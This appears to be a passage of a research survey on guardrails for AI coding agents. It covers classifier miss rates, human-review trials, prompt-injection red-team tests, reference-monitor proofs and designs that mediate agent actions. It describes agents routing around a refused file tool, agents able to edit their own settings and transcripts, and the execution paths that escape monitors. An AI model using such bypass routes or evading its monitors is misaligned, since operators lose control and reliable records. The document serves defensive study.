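Each guardrail judged its own agent's actions, so the rows can't be used to rank the products. The verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's guardrail missed 13, 10 and 16.

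For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A classifier couldn't have known the rule, so these misses are weak evidence about its judgement. But the sentences added to state the permitted scope came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will rarely describe the scope so completely. The added sentences also helped the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

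The researchers also estimated how much withholding tool results weakens a checker, by rebuilding one like Qwen Code's and running it with nine models. Adding tool results didn't help with the original requests, where the miss rate went from 58% to 62%, but it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the requests stated the scope. The gain was largest when the agent cancelled jobs by their ID numbers, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the command alone doesn't show who owns a job. Withholding tool results therefore weakens the checker most when the user has been precise. None of these inputs contained planted instructions, so the study doesn't measure how much protection Anthropic gains by withholding tool results.

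Using a stronger model did not reliably fix the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its classifier, Claude Code missed only 1 of the 24 actions, but the model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Codex had a different weakness, in that its reviewer approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. The reviewer separately rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a remark that the effect was small or reversible.

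### Harm hidden in the code that a command runs

Even a precise request doesn't help if the command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a project's standard clean-up command. In one project the command deletes only temporary build files, but in another, a file in the project makes it delete the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases. Anthropic's prompt tells the classifier to consider scripts the agent wrote during the session, but a script already in the repository doesn't appear in the tool calls.

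Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, and 62.7% of them ended in harm under auto mode. They replaced auto mode's classifier with a check that runs each command in an isolated container and shows a judge what changed. If the judge blocks the command, the system restores the container to its earlier state. With this check, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the difference was smaller: 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 10.0% with the check.

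The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the results test auto mode's design and not Anthropic's models. They also invented the alternative check themselves. It can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as a message to an outside server, so they had to disable the network.

### A trial against human reviewers

Whether auto mode's error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative, which for many users is reviewing each action themselves. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August post. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even higher share. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.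 This fits the idea that people approve requests out of habit, but users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic paid for a trial, run through a research vendor, with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval never ran the command. Auto mode judged the same commands.

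The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
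| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and auto mode, 110 would still have run, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. Reviewers this inattentive would therefore have added almost no protection. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

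With so many testers, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the setting could account for part of it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with access to a company's live database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than the cases of disputed consent that caused most of its misses in March. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, or how many harmless ones auto mode blocked in the trial.

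The trial is good evidence that auto mode catches more of the obvious dangers than a person who approves requests with little attention, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review. In March, Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

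### Records of real sessions

Anthropic examined users' Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 or more out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm this severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

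This was Anthropic's own analysis, and it is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

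Customer accounts are even weaker evidence. In *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. They could all be false alarms, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

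### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

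Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The rate covers both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the rate on new attacks alone may be somewhat higher. The separate set is still good evidence that the classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. In the post, Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the pilot or whether the improved classifier blocks more harmless actions. Because the attacks were inserted into existing records, the test also can't show what an agent would do after a denial.

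Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, withheld from Anthropic, ten times each per model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode, which has neither the reviewer nor the sandbox.

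The comparison reveals very little about auto mode itself, because the latest Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. For Codex, the drop from 19.03% to 5.83% is better evidence that safeguards outside the model helped, although the figures don't show how much of it came from the reviewer and how much from the sandbox.

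The attacks had been tuned to work on an older Claude model, so a new attack aimed at the current ones might do better. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, and if each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The comparison with OpenAI may already be out of date, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The test also left out the protections in both companies' browser tools.

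Results depend heavily on the choice of attack. In an outside finding from August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attacker's code to run in up to 80% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed.

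## Theory and formal proofs: when an agent cannot change or avoid its guardrail

Testing can find attacks that get past a guardrail, but it can't show that no others exist. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, made the same point about "tiger teams", groups that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. If a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, and at the time no known team had failed. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, if its assumptions hold in the real system.

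### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would write and run their own programs, and a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. A coding agent with a shell is in a similar position because it runs programs on a machine that may also hold its guardrail. Anderson saw little chance of securing existing systems by adding controls to them.

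The study introduced the reference monitor, a checker that stands between programs and the resources they request. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) restates its three requirements: it must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to validate.

"Always invoked", also called complete mediation, means that the monitor checks every relevant action before it takes effect. In the repository example, a check on tool calls meets this requirement when the agent directly requests a branch deletion. It fails when the agent runs a clean-up script that deletes the branch, because the check receives only the command that starts the script.

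"Tamper-proof" means that the agent can't alter, replace or stop the monitor. A guardrail isn't tamper-proof if the agent can use its shell to edit the guardrail's settings file. Moving the guardrail and its settings to another machine, or to an account whose files the agent can't modify, prevents those edits.

A monitor is "small enough to validate" if people, perhaps with the help of proof software, can show that it works correctly in every case. This is realistic for a short program that permits pushes to one named branch, but not for a harness with all its plug-ins.

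Now suppose the operator just writes "never delete branches on the shared server" in the agent's prompt. This instruction meets none of the three requirements. It doesn't intercept requests, so the harness will still carry out a deletion if the model requests one. It isn't tamper-proof, because the model receives it alongside the style guide, and text planted there may cause the model to ignore it. Nobody can validate it, because its effect depends on how a very large model responds to every possible context. The instruction may still make harmful requests rarer, as safety training does.

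Privilege separation is a common way to stop an agent from bypassing a monitor. The designer splits the system so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few powers, and a small separate part holds the dangerous ones. Anthropic's separate push service is an example, since an agent that bypasses it has no credential to push with.

### Why a judge should advise and not enforce

A large model used as a judge can meet two of the three requirements. The operator can run it on a separate server, where the agent can't change its weights or policy, and can send every tool call through it. But nobody can validate its answers for every case. The judge also reads text that the agent wrote, even if only the command itself, so an agent that can't tamper with the judge can still evade it by influencing its verdict.

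Designers usually respond by having a small gate with fixed rules enforce the limits, with classifiers in an advisory role. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a typical version, in which classifiers inspect each tool call before it reaches the gate. The classifiers carry no formal guarantee, but they can catch suspicious content that the gate has no rule for, provide readable reasons for a refusal, and refer unclear cases to a person. An action has to pass both layers, so an attacker who fools the classifiers still can't do anything the gate forbids.

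Kairos, built by Hempel and colleagues, gives its judge more power. The judge can't reverse a refusal, but it can release actions that the gate's rules don't decide. An attacker who fools the judge can therefore cause harm, but only through those actions.

The gate can apply only precisely stated rules, so it can't determine what "clean up" includes unless the operator has listed the branches the agent may delete.

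### A soundness proof, step by step

David and colleagues designed their system for agents that look for security holes in websites. Such an agent has to attack the sites it is authorised to test and leave all others alone. The operator writes a contract, and a monitor compares each of the agent's effects with it. An effect is something the agent does to the outside world, such as sending a network request, opening a file or starting a program. The monitor allows an effect only if it meets five conditions, shown here with possible rules for the repository example:

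| Condition | What the monitor checks | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the contract cover this target? | Only the project folder and the project's server |
| Allowed | Does the contract permit this kind of effect? | Edit files; push to the agent's own branch |
| Not forbidden | Does any prohibition apply? | Never delete a branch on the server |
| Budget | Would the running total stay within its limit? | At most 20 pushes |
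| Disclosure | May this kind of data go to this destination? | Passwords may not leave the project |

A prohibition overrides a permission. For the budget, the monitor keeps a running total and checks that:

cost of the new effect + cost of all earlier effects ≤ budget

After 19 pushes, this rule allows one more and refuses the next.

A sequence of effects satisfies the contract if each effect met all five conditions, given the effects before it. The soundness theorem states that whatever the agent proposes, the sequence that the monitor lets through satisfies the contract. The proof is by induction:

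1. Before the agent has done anything, the sequence is empty, so it contains no violation.
2. Suppose the sequence satisfies the contract so far, and the agent proposes another effect.
3. If the monitor refuses the effect, the sequence doesn't change, so it still satisfies the contract.
4. If the monitor allows the effect, then the effect met all five conditions given exactly this sequence. The earlier effects haven't changed, so the longer sequence also satisfies the contract.
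5. The same reasoning applies to every further proposal, so the result holds after any finite number of them.

The proof uses no facts about the agent, so it holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent or the model is deliberately trying to break the contract. David and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The argument is short because the monitor, by definition, allows only what the contract permits. Nearly all the difficulty lies in what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, which is that every effect goes through the monitor before it happens and that the monitor receives a correct description of it. If either part fails, the monitor's record can satisfy the contract while the agent's real effects violate it.

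For example, a clean-up script might delete three branches on the shared server over a connection that bypasses the monitor, so none of the deletions is recorded. Or every push might go through the monitor, but with a description that names only the server, not the branch or the operation. Deleting a colleague's branch then has the same description as a routine push, so the monitor allows it. In both cases the proof is still valid, but it applies to the recorded effects, not the real ones.

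The monitor's position limits how much a description can contain. David and colleagues note that a monitor in the kernel can identify where an encrypted web request is going, but not whether it reads or changes something. A contract that depends on this difference needs a monitor that receives the request before encryption. Lean can't check whether a particular deployment meets the assumption, because that requires measuring coverage. David and colleagues didn't build or test a working monitor.

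Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't cover a secret hidden inside a permitted upload unless the software that describes the upload reports the secret. It also can't correct a badly written contract. If the operator forgets to prohibit branch deletion and the other rules permit it, the monitor will allow it.

David and colleagues show that no procedure for inspecting tools before an agent uses them can perfectly replace a runtime monitor if the tools are written in a general-purpose programming language. Suppose a tool runs another program and deletes a branch only if that program finishes. To decide whether the tool will ever attempt a deletion, the inspector would have to decide whether an arbitrary program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. An inspector can reject every tool that might be dangerous, but will then reject some harmless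 ones too. A runtime monitor has an easier task because it only has to judge each effect as the tool attempts it.

### Kairos: holding effects at the boundary

Kairos is designed so that complete mediation doesn't depend on the harness. The agent and everything it starts run inside a microVM, a small virtual machine connected to the outside only by channels for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. Tool calls and scripts the agent wrote reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations, so the clean-up script would no longer get around the check.

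Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. They argue for these from the design, without a machine-checked proof. The argument assumes that the virtual machine has no way out that bypasses the monitor, and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly. It also assumes that the company supplying the model doesn't collude with the attacker, because the monitor logs traffic to that company but always lets it through.

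The second guarantee lets the monitor postpone a decision. The monitor saves the agent's file changes in a separate copy and can hold back a network request while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the monitor has to decide immediately.

In one example, an agent setting up a repository reads a guide with instructions to install a hook, here a script that runs whenever someone commits changes. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the monitor holds the change instead of refusing it. When the agent later commits its work, the hook tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the attempt, and the judge discards the hook because there is now clear evidence of an attack.

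These guarantees ensure that the monitor decides on every effect, but not that it decides correctly. Its rules release an effect if the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. The monitor traces values by matching text, so Hempel and colleagues have to assume that the agent doesn't disguise the values. They measure the quality of the monitor's decisions rather than guarantee it.

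With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the success rate of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. In this test, the fixed rules provided the security, while the judge let the agent complete more tasks. When the researchers removed the judge and refused everything the rules didn't settle, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

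The judge was a weaker point against adaptive attacks. Kairos cut the success rate of *AutoDojo*'s attacks from 52.4% to 8.8%, a far better result than PromptGuard 2's in a similar test. The remaining successes came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, because the judge took the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. This attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew more about the judge might succeed more often.

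Holding effects can also prevent the agent from completing its tasks. On a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Most of the loss came from later steps that depended on something the monitor was holding.

None of these benchmarks tested the virtual machine. Their tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that gave the monitor the tool name and arguments for each call. The real boundary would supply only file operations and network requests, so the monitor's decisions may be less accurate in practice. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

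### Agenra: a verified core that counts permissions

In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the monitor that checks each call at runtime is written in Lean, and the researchers proved properties of many of its functions. This narrows the usual gap between a proof about a model of the monitor and the code that runs.

Agenra focuses on permissions that run out. In its main example, an agent is allowed to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The core checks that the text came from the approved filtering step, that the address came from a designated directory, and that the permission hasn't been used. It marks the permission as used before the mail program runs and doesn't restore it if sending fails, so an agent can't get a second attempt by causing an error.

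A guardrail's rules are hard to change safely when permissions can be used up. Suppose an agent may delete branches A and B once each, under two permissions that the core tries in order. Permission 1 covers B and permission 2 covers A. The operator then widens permission 1 to cover either branch. If the agent deletes A first, the core uses up permission 1. The agent can then no longer delete B, which the operator meant to allow, but it can restore A and delete it again under permission 2, which the operator never intended.

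Shivakumar and colleagues prove conditions under which a change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls. On 51 changes they wrote themselves, their checker approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't mean a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every permitted sequence but also allows a second send.

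The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that each tool does only what its description declares. When the researchers registered a deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, the core allowed an undeclared deletion. The soundness proof has the same weakness, since a correct monitor can fail if it receives a wrong description.

The proofs also don't cover the Python code around the core, which translates the policy for the core and carries out approved calls. The separation between agent and monitor depends on the agent using only the interface it was given. Shivakumar and colleagues say this separation wouldn't contain arbitrary Python code running in the same process. A coding agent would therefore also need something like Kairos's virtual machine.

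In live trials, fixed attacks got an unguarded agent based on the Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simple handwritten guard. The trials show no security advantage from the verified core. They also used an early policy that didn't require the text to come from the filtering step. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, the core enforced this policy correctly but still allowed five messages with text from the wrong source, while the handwritten guard allowed none. Adding the missing rule to the policy fixed the problem.

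### Sovereign Execution Broker: an agent without credentials

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply privilege separation to agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credentials to change a live system. It can only send proposed changes to a separate admission service, which reviews each proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate for that exact change. The broker then checks the certificate, obtains a temporary credential limited to the approved action, and makes the change.

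Suppose an agent has a certificate to open a network port for a new service, but someone shuts down the relevant part of the network before the agent uses it. The broker compares the current state of the system with its state at the time of approval, finds the difference and refuses the request. It also refuses if the request differs from the certificate, or if the certificate has expired, been revoked or already been used. For the repository, this would mean a separate certificate for each push or deletion on the shared server.

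He and Yu's theorem is that an untrusted agent can't change a live system without a valid certificate that matches the change. They sketch a proof by cases but didn't check it by machine. For the case where the agent bypasses the broker, they rely directly on the assumption that the cloud platform rejects changes from everyone except the broker. This is complete mediation again, but here it depends on the platform's permission settings, which an administrator can inspect. A single forgotten password or access key in the agent's environment would break this assumption.

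He and Yu tested a prototype with nine kinds of invalid request or system fault, such as altered requests and reused certificates, and ran 1,000 cases of each. The broker rejected all 9,000. This is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but the researchers chose faults the checks were built to catch, so the test provides little evidence about unexpected attacks.

The prototype also has short windows of exposure. The broker checks for revoked certificates every five seconds, and in one test it took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing them. Temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud last at least 15 minutes, longer than most single changes need. If a credential leaked, the limits attached to it would have to contain the damage.

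The admission service, not the broker, judges whether a certified change is a good idea. It can use a panel of models like the one described in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. The proof shows that the agent can't avoid the service's decision, but it doesn't show that the decision is right. If the models make the same mistake and approve a harmful change, the broker will carry it out.

### The operator is outside the proofs

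All four designs restrict the agent but leave considerable power with the people who run it. David and colleagues let the operator write the contract, and Shivakumar and colleagues trust the application to install the right policy. The theorem by He and Yu excludes emergency accounts and relies on the cloud platform's permission settings, which some administrator must be able to change. Hempel and colleagues trust the operator and the host computer. Kairos's three guarantees would hold even if an operator gave it a policy that releases everything, because they require only that the monitor release each effect before it takes place.

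## Measurements of which agent actions reach a guardrail

The proofs about runtime monitors assume complete mediation, but a real agent may act through a route that has no guardrail. A classifier's miss rate usually excludes these actions. Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of the harmful actions it receives, and a fifth of all harmful actions never reach it. The real miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%.

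Toyoda and colleagues built a program called guardscope to find which actions a guardrail never receives. It first predicts from a guardrail's source code which kinds of action the guardrail can check. It then runs a fixed set of actions and compares the guardrail's records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel.

### Fifteen paths from a decision to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect. The paths differ in which program carries out the action, how the request travels, and whether the harness issues a tool call for it.

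Some tools are part of the harness and either compute something in memory or read and write files directly. Other tools start a separate program, such as the project's tests, which may finish with the tool call or keep running afterwards. The harness can also send a request to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent and runs on the same machine or elsewhere on the network.

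Other paths are easier to overlook. A program the agent started can open its own network connection. The agent can delegate work to a second agent or schedule a job to run later. A tool server can send a request back to the harness. Some harnesses apply edits directly from the model's text, with no tool call to authorise them.

In the repository example, the agent might fetch the style guide through a tool server, rename files with a built-in tool and run the tests as a separate program. Each action takes a different path, so a guardrail may check one and never receive the others.

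The list of fifteen paths may be incomplete. The researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's.

### What each placement can check

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out which paths a guardrail can check from each of eight placements, ranging from no guardrail to one in the kernel. This table shows five of these placements. The third column counts paths that a guardrail checks only if the operator has set up the system suitably.

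| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | Further paths, depending on the setup | What the guardrail can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway to remote tool servers | 1 | 3 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway to all tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 4 | The full content of each request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
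| Rule engine inside the harness's process | 5 | 1 | Argument values, but not the tool name or session |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history, but no content, tool name or session |

The second gateway's network block also prevents direct connections, although the guardrail never evaluates them. The only tools the kernel definitely misses are those that only compute something in memory, and the harness's own checks cover these.

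Most existing products have narrow coverage. Toyoda and colleagues found that gateways were the largest group among the products they classified. They found only one guardrail that makes its decisions in the kernel, a research system called ActPlane.

According to their analysis, five paths avoid every placement above the kernel:

- direct file and network operations by the harness's built-in tools
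- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- processes that outlive their tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

No combination of gateways and harness checks covers these five paths, so Toyoda and colleagues conclude that stacking such guardrails adds information but no coverage. This holds for those paths but not in general. In their analysis, adding the harness's checks to a basic gateway raises the number of checked paths from one to five. Adding a gateway to a harness that already checks its tool calls gains much less, mainly a fuller view of requests the harness was already checking.

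### What the test runs recorded

To test the analysis, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions under each placement, without a model, so that every run was identical. Seven actions called tool servers, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. Before each run, guardscope confirmed that the guardrail was working by sending it an action it had to refuse.

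An action counted as checked if the guardrail had recorded a decision on it, and as bypassed if the kernel sensor detected the action but the guardrail had recorded no decision. If something outside the guardrail, such as a network filter, blocked the action, it counted as prevented. A refusal counted only if the sensor showed that the action hadn't happened. Comparing the guardrail's log with the sensor's record is necessary because the log contains only the actions that reached the guardrail, so it can look complete when it isn't.

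The basic gateway checked only calls to remote tool servers. Together, the harness's permission checks and a gateway covered all seven tool-server calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any guardrail decision.

In the kernel-level run, ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed eight others, including all seven tool-server calls and one network message. A kernel-level guardrail could in theory check far more, but it sees only the events it is set up to receive from the kernel. The result is consistent with ActPlane's design, since Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) promise in *ActPlane* only that it checks every event delivered to a point in the kernel where they have configured a check.

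The harness checks received the seven actions that ActPlane missed as tool-server calls, and ActPlane received seven of the eight that the harness missed. Together, the two layers would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining them but don't report a run that did.

The runs leave most of the analysis untested because the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, and only one of the five that are said to avoid everything above the kernel. The evidence for those four paths is fairly good, because the basic gateway gave the same counts with two different harnesses and most placements gave the same counts on two types of processor.

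A guardrail can also check an action and judge it incorrectly. A guardrail that received every action and allowed them all would have perfect coverage and a miss rate of 100%. The single denial in the kernel-level run shows that ActPlane can stop an action, but it is little evidence of how well ActPlane would choose which ones to stop.

### Why the kernel sees much and understands little

Programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs and use the network, so nearly every path passes through it, whichever tool the agent used. But most of a request's meaning is lost by the time it reaches the kernel. When the agent in the repository example pushes its work, the kernel handles a connection to the shared server, with no record that the user asked for a tidy-up. The kernel also handles requests from unrelated programs, which a guardrail has to separate from the agent's.

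Zheng and colleagues estimated how often the missing context matters. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were rules about the agent's behaviour. About 83% of the rules concerned something that a system-level check could in principle observe, such as a command or a change to a file. But turning 73.6% of those rules into concrete checks required knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, to enforce "run the full test suite before committing", a guardrail needs to have the command that runs the full suite.

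The 83% also overstates what ActPlane could enforce, because it includes rules about what files contain. Those make up 38% of all the rules, and ActPlane doesn't handle them. A third of the remaining 45% or so depend on the order of events or on where data came from, so the guardrail has to keep a record of what happened earlier. AI agents labelled the statements, but people reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed with the labels.

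ActPlane tries to supply the context by letting the agent write rules. An agent that has read the repository can name the test command in a rule, and the kernel then enforces that rule on every program the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen the operator's rules, which were in place before it started. An attacker who controls the agent could therefore make the agent's own rules useless but couldn't weaken the operator's.

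On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, using rules that a model wrote before each task. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%, and by up to 8.4% in a demanding test that compiled an operating-system kernel.

### Limits that belong to a single tool

The results so far describe where a guardrail could sit. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where the limits actually are in three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They compared agents with a list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found no counterpart for 65, most of them protections. They then tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed it for 2.

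Each run used a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of the model. In others, the same OpenAI model chose the actions in all three products. The researchers inspected the container to determine the outcome, because a tool's report can be wrong, and they counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

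In these measurements, limits often applied to one tool and not to the whole agent. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but another tool had no such limit. When the task called for a file outside the folder, the agent used the other tool to write it in all five runs, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. The agent wasn't under attack and was only trying to finish its task.

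The gap appeared in a mode that removes most protections. In the more restrictive modes, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which protections remain after a user turns off the main ones than of how a default installation behaves.

Gemini CLI's file tool is also a partial counterexample to guardscope's analysis, which lists direct file operations by built-in tools among the five paths that nothing above the kernel can check. Developers can evidently build a check into such a tool, but that check covers only that tool.

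*Beyond Guardrails* (Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, 2026) compared removing some of an agent's tools with restricting the underlying system by making a protected file unreadable and blocking the network destination used in the test. With only the tools removed, direct tests could still read the file, reach the destination and start programs, each in three out of three attempts.

They then gave an agent a repository with planted instructions to read the protected file and send its contents away. The agent obtained the contents in 6 of 10 runs both with the tools removed and with no restrictions. With the system restricted, it tried to read the file in 8 of 10 runs and never succeeded. The experiment used one small model, and zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. But the direct tests had shown that removing tools left the file readable, which makes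 the reason for the difference fairly clear.

### Sub-agents, records and reviewers

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent delegates work. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Delegation therefore didn't let an agent escape this limit, but it also didn't restrict the sub-agent's permissions to what its smaller task needed.

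In the most permissive mode, the agents in all three products could edit their own settings files, though the researchers didn't test whether the products would adopt the changed settings. In the same mode, Claude Code and Codex also let the agent rewrite the transcript of its actions. This is a good reason to measure coverage with a separate sensor, as guardscope does, rather than from the transcript.

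The results for model-based reviewers were more reassuring. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of reviewer failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. Both systems blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries.

The researchers chose not to look for inputs that would get a harmful action approved, so they didn't measure how easily an agent could mislead either reviewer. Because they used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer in both products, their results also don't measure the accuracy of Anthropic's classifier.

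Most of the real-model results come from five runs each, so even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. These results are for particular versions of the products, run without their interactive interfaces. Li and colleagues have reported several of the problems to the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

### Whether a stop takes effect

Even if an action reaches a guardrail and the guardrail refers it to a person, the harness still has to wait for the answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks that developers use to build agents. Khan checked four expectations:

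- Nothing that needs approval happens while the agent is waiting for a decision.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a paused run doesn't repeat an action.
- Nothing more happens once the framework has reported that a run was cancelled or ran out of time.

The names and documentation of the stop functions imply these guarantees, but the frameworks' developers don't formally promise them. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves it to the developers to say which are bugs.

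The tests didn't need a model. Each used the smallest workflow that could show the problem and recorded when and how often an action took effect. Five of the six frameworks can pause to ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that had asked for approval. An action running in parallel still took effect, and a later rejection came too late to prevent it.

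To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same branch. The failure is therefore predictable, and a faster reviewer couldn't prevent it. A developer can avoid this particular problem by putting each risky action behind its own approval step.

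The other stop functions had faults too. After a pause, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated an action they had already carried out, while three other frameworks didn't. In every framework, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in Claude Code, which reported that it had stopped a background task although the process was still running. Codex stopped its task correctly, so the problem is avoidable.

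How often an action takes effect during an approval pause depends largely on how often the model requests several actions at once. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such requests. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. It happened every time a model made the combined request, as expected from the earlier tests, because the workflow put the risky action beside the approval step.

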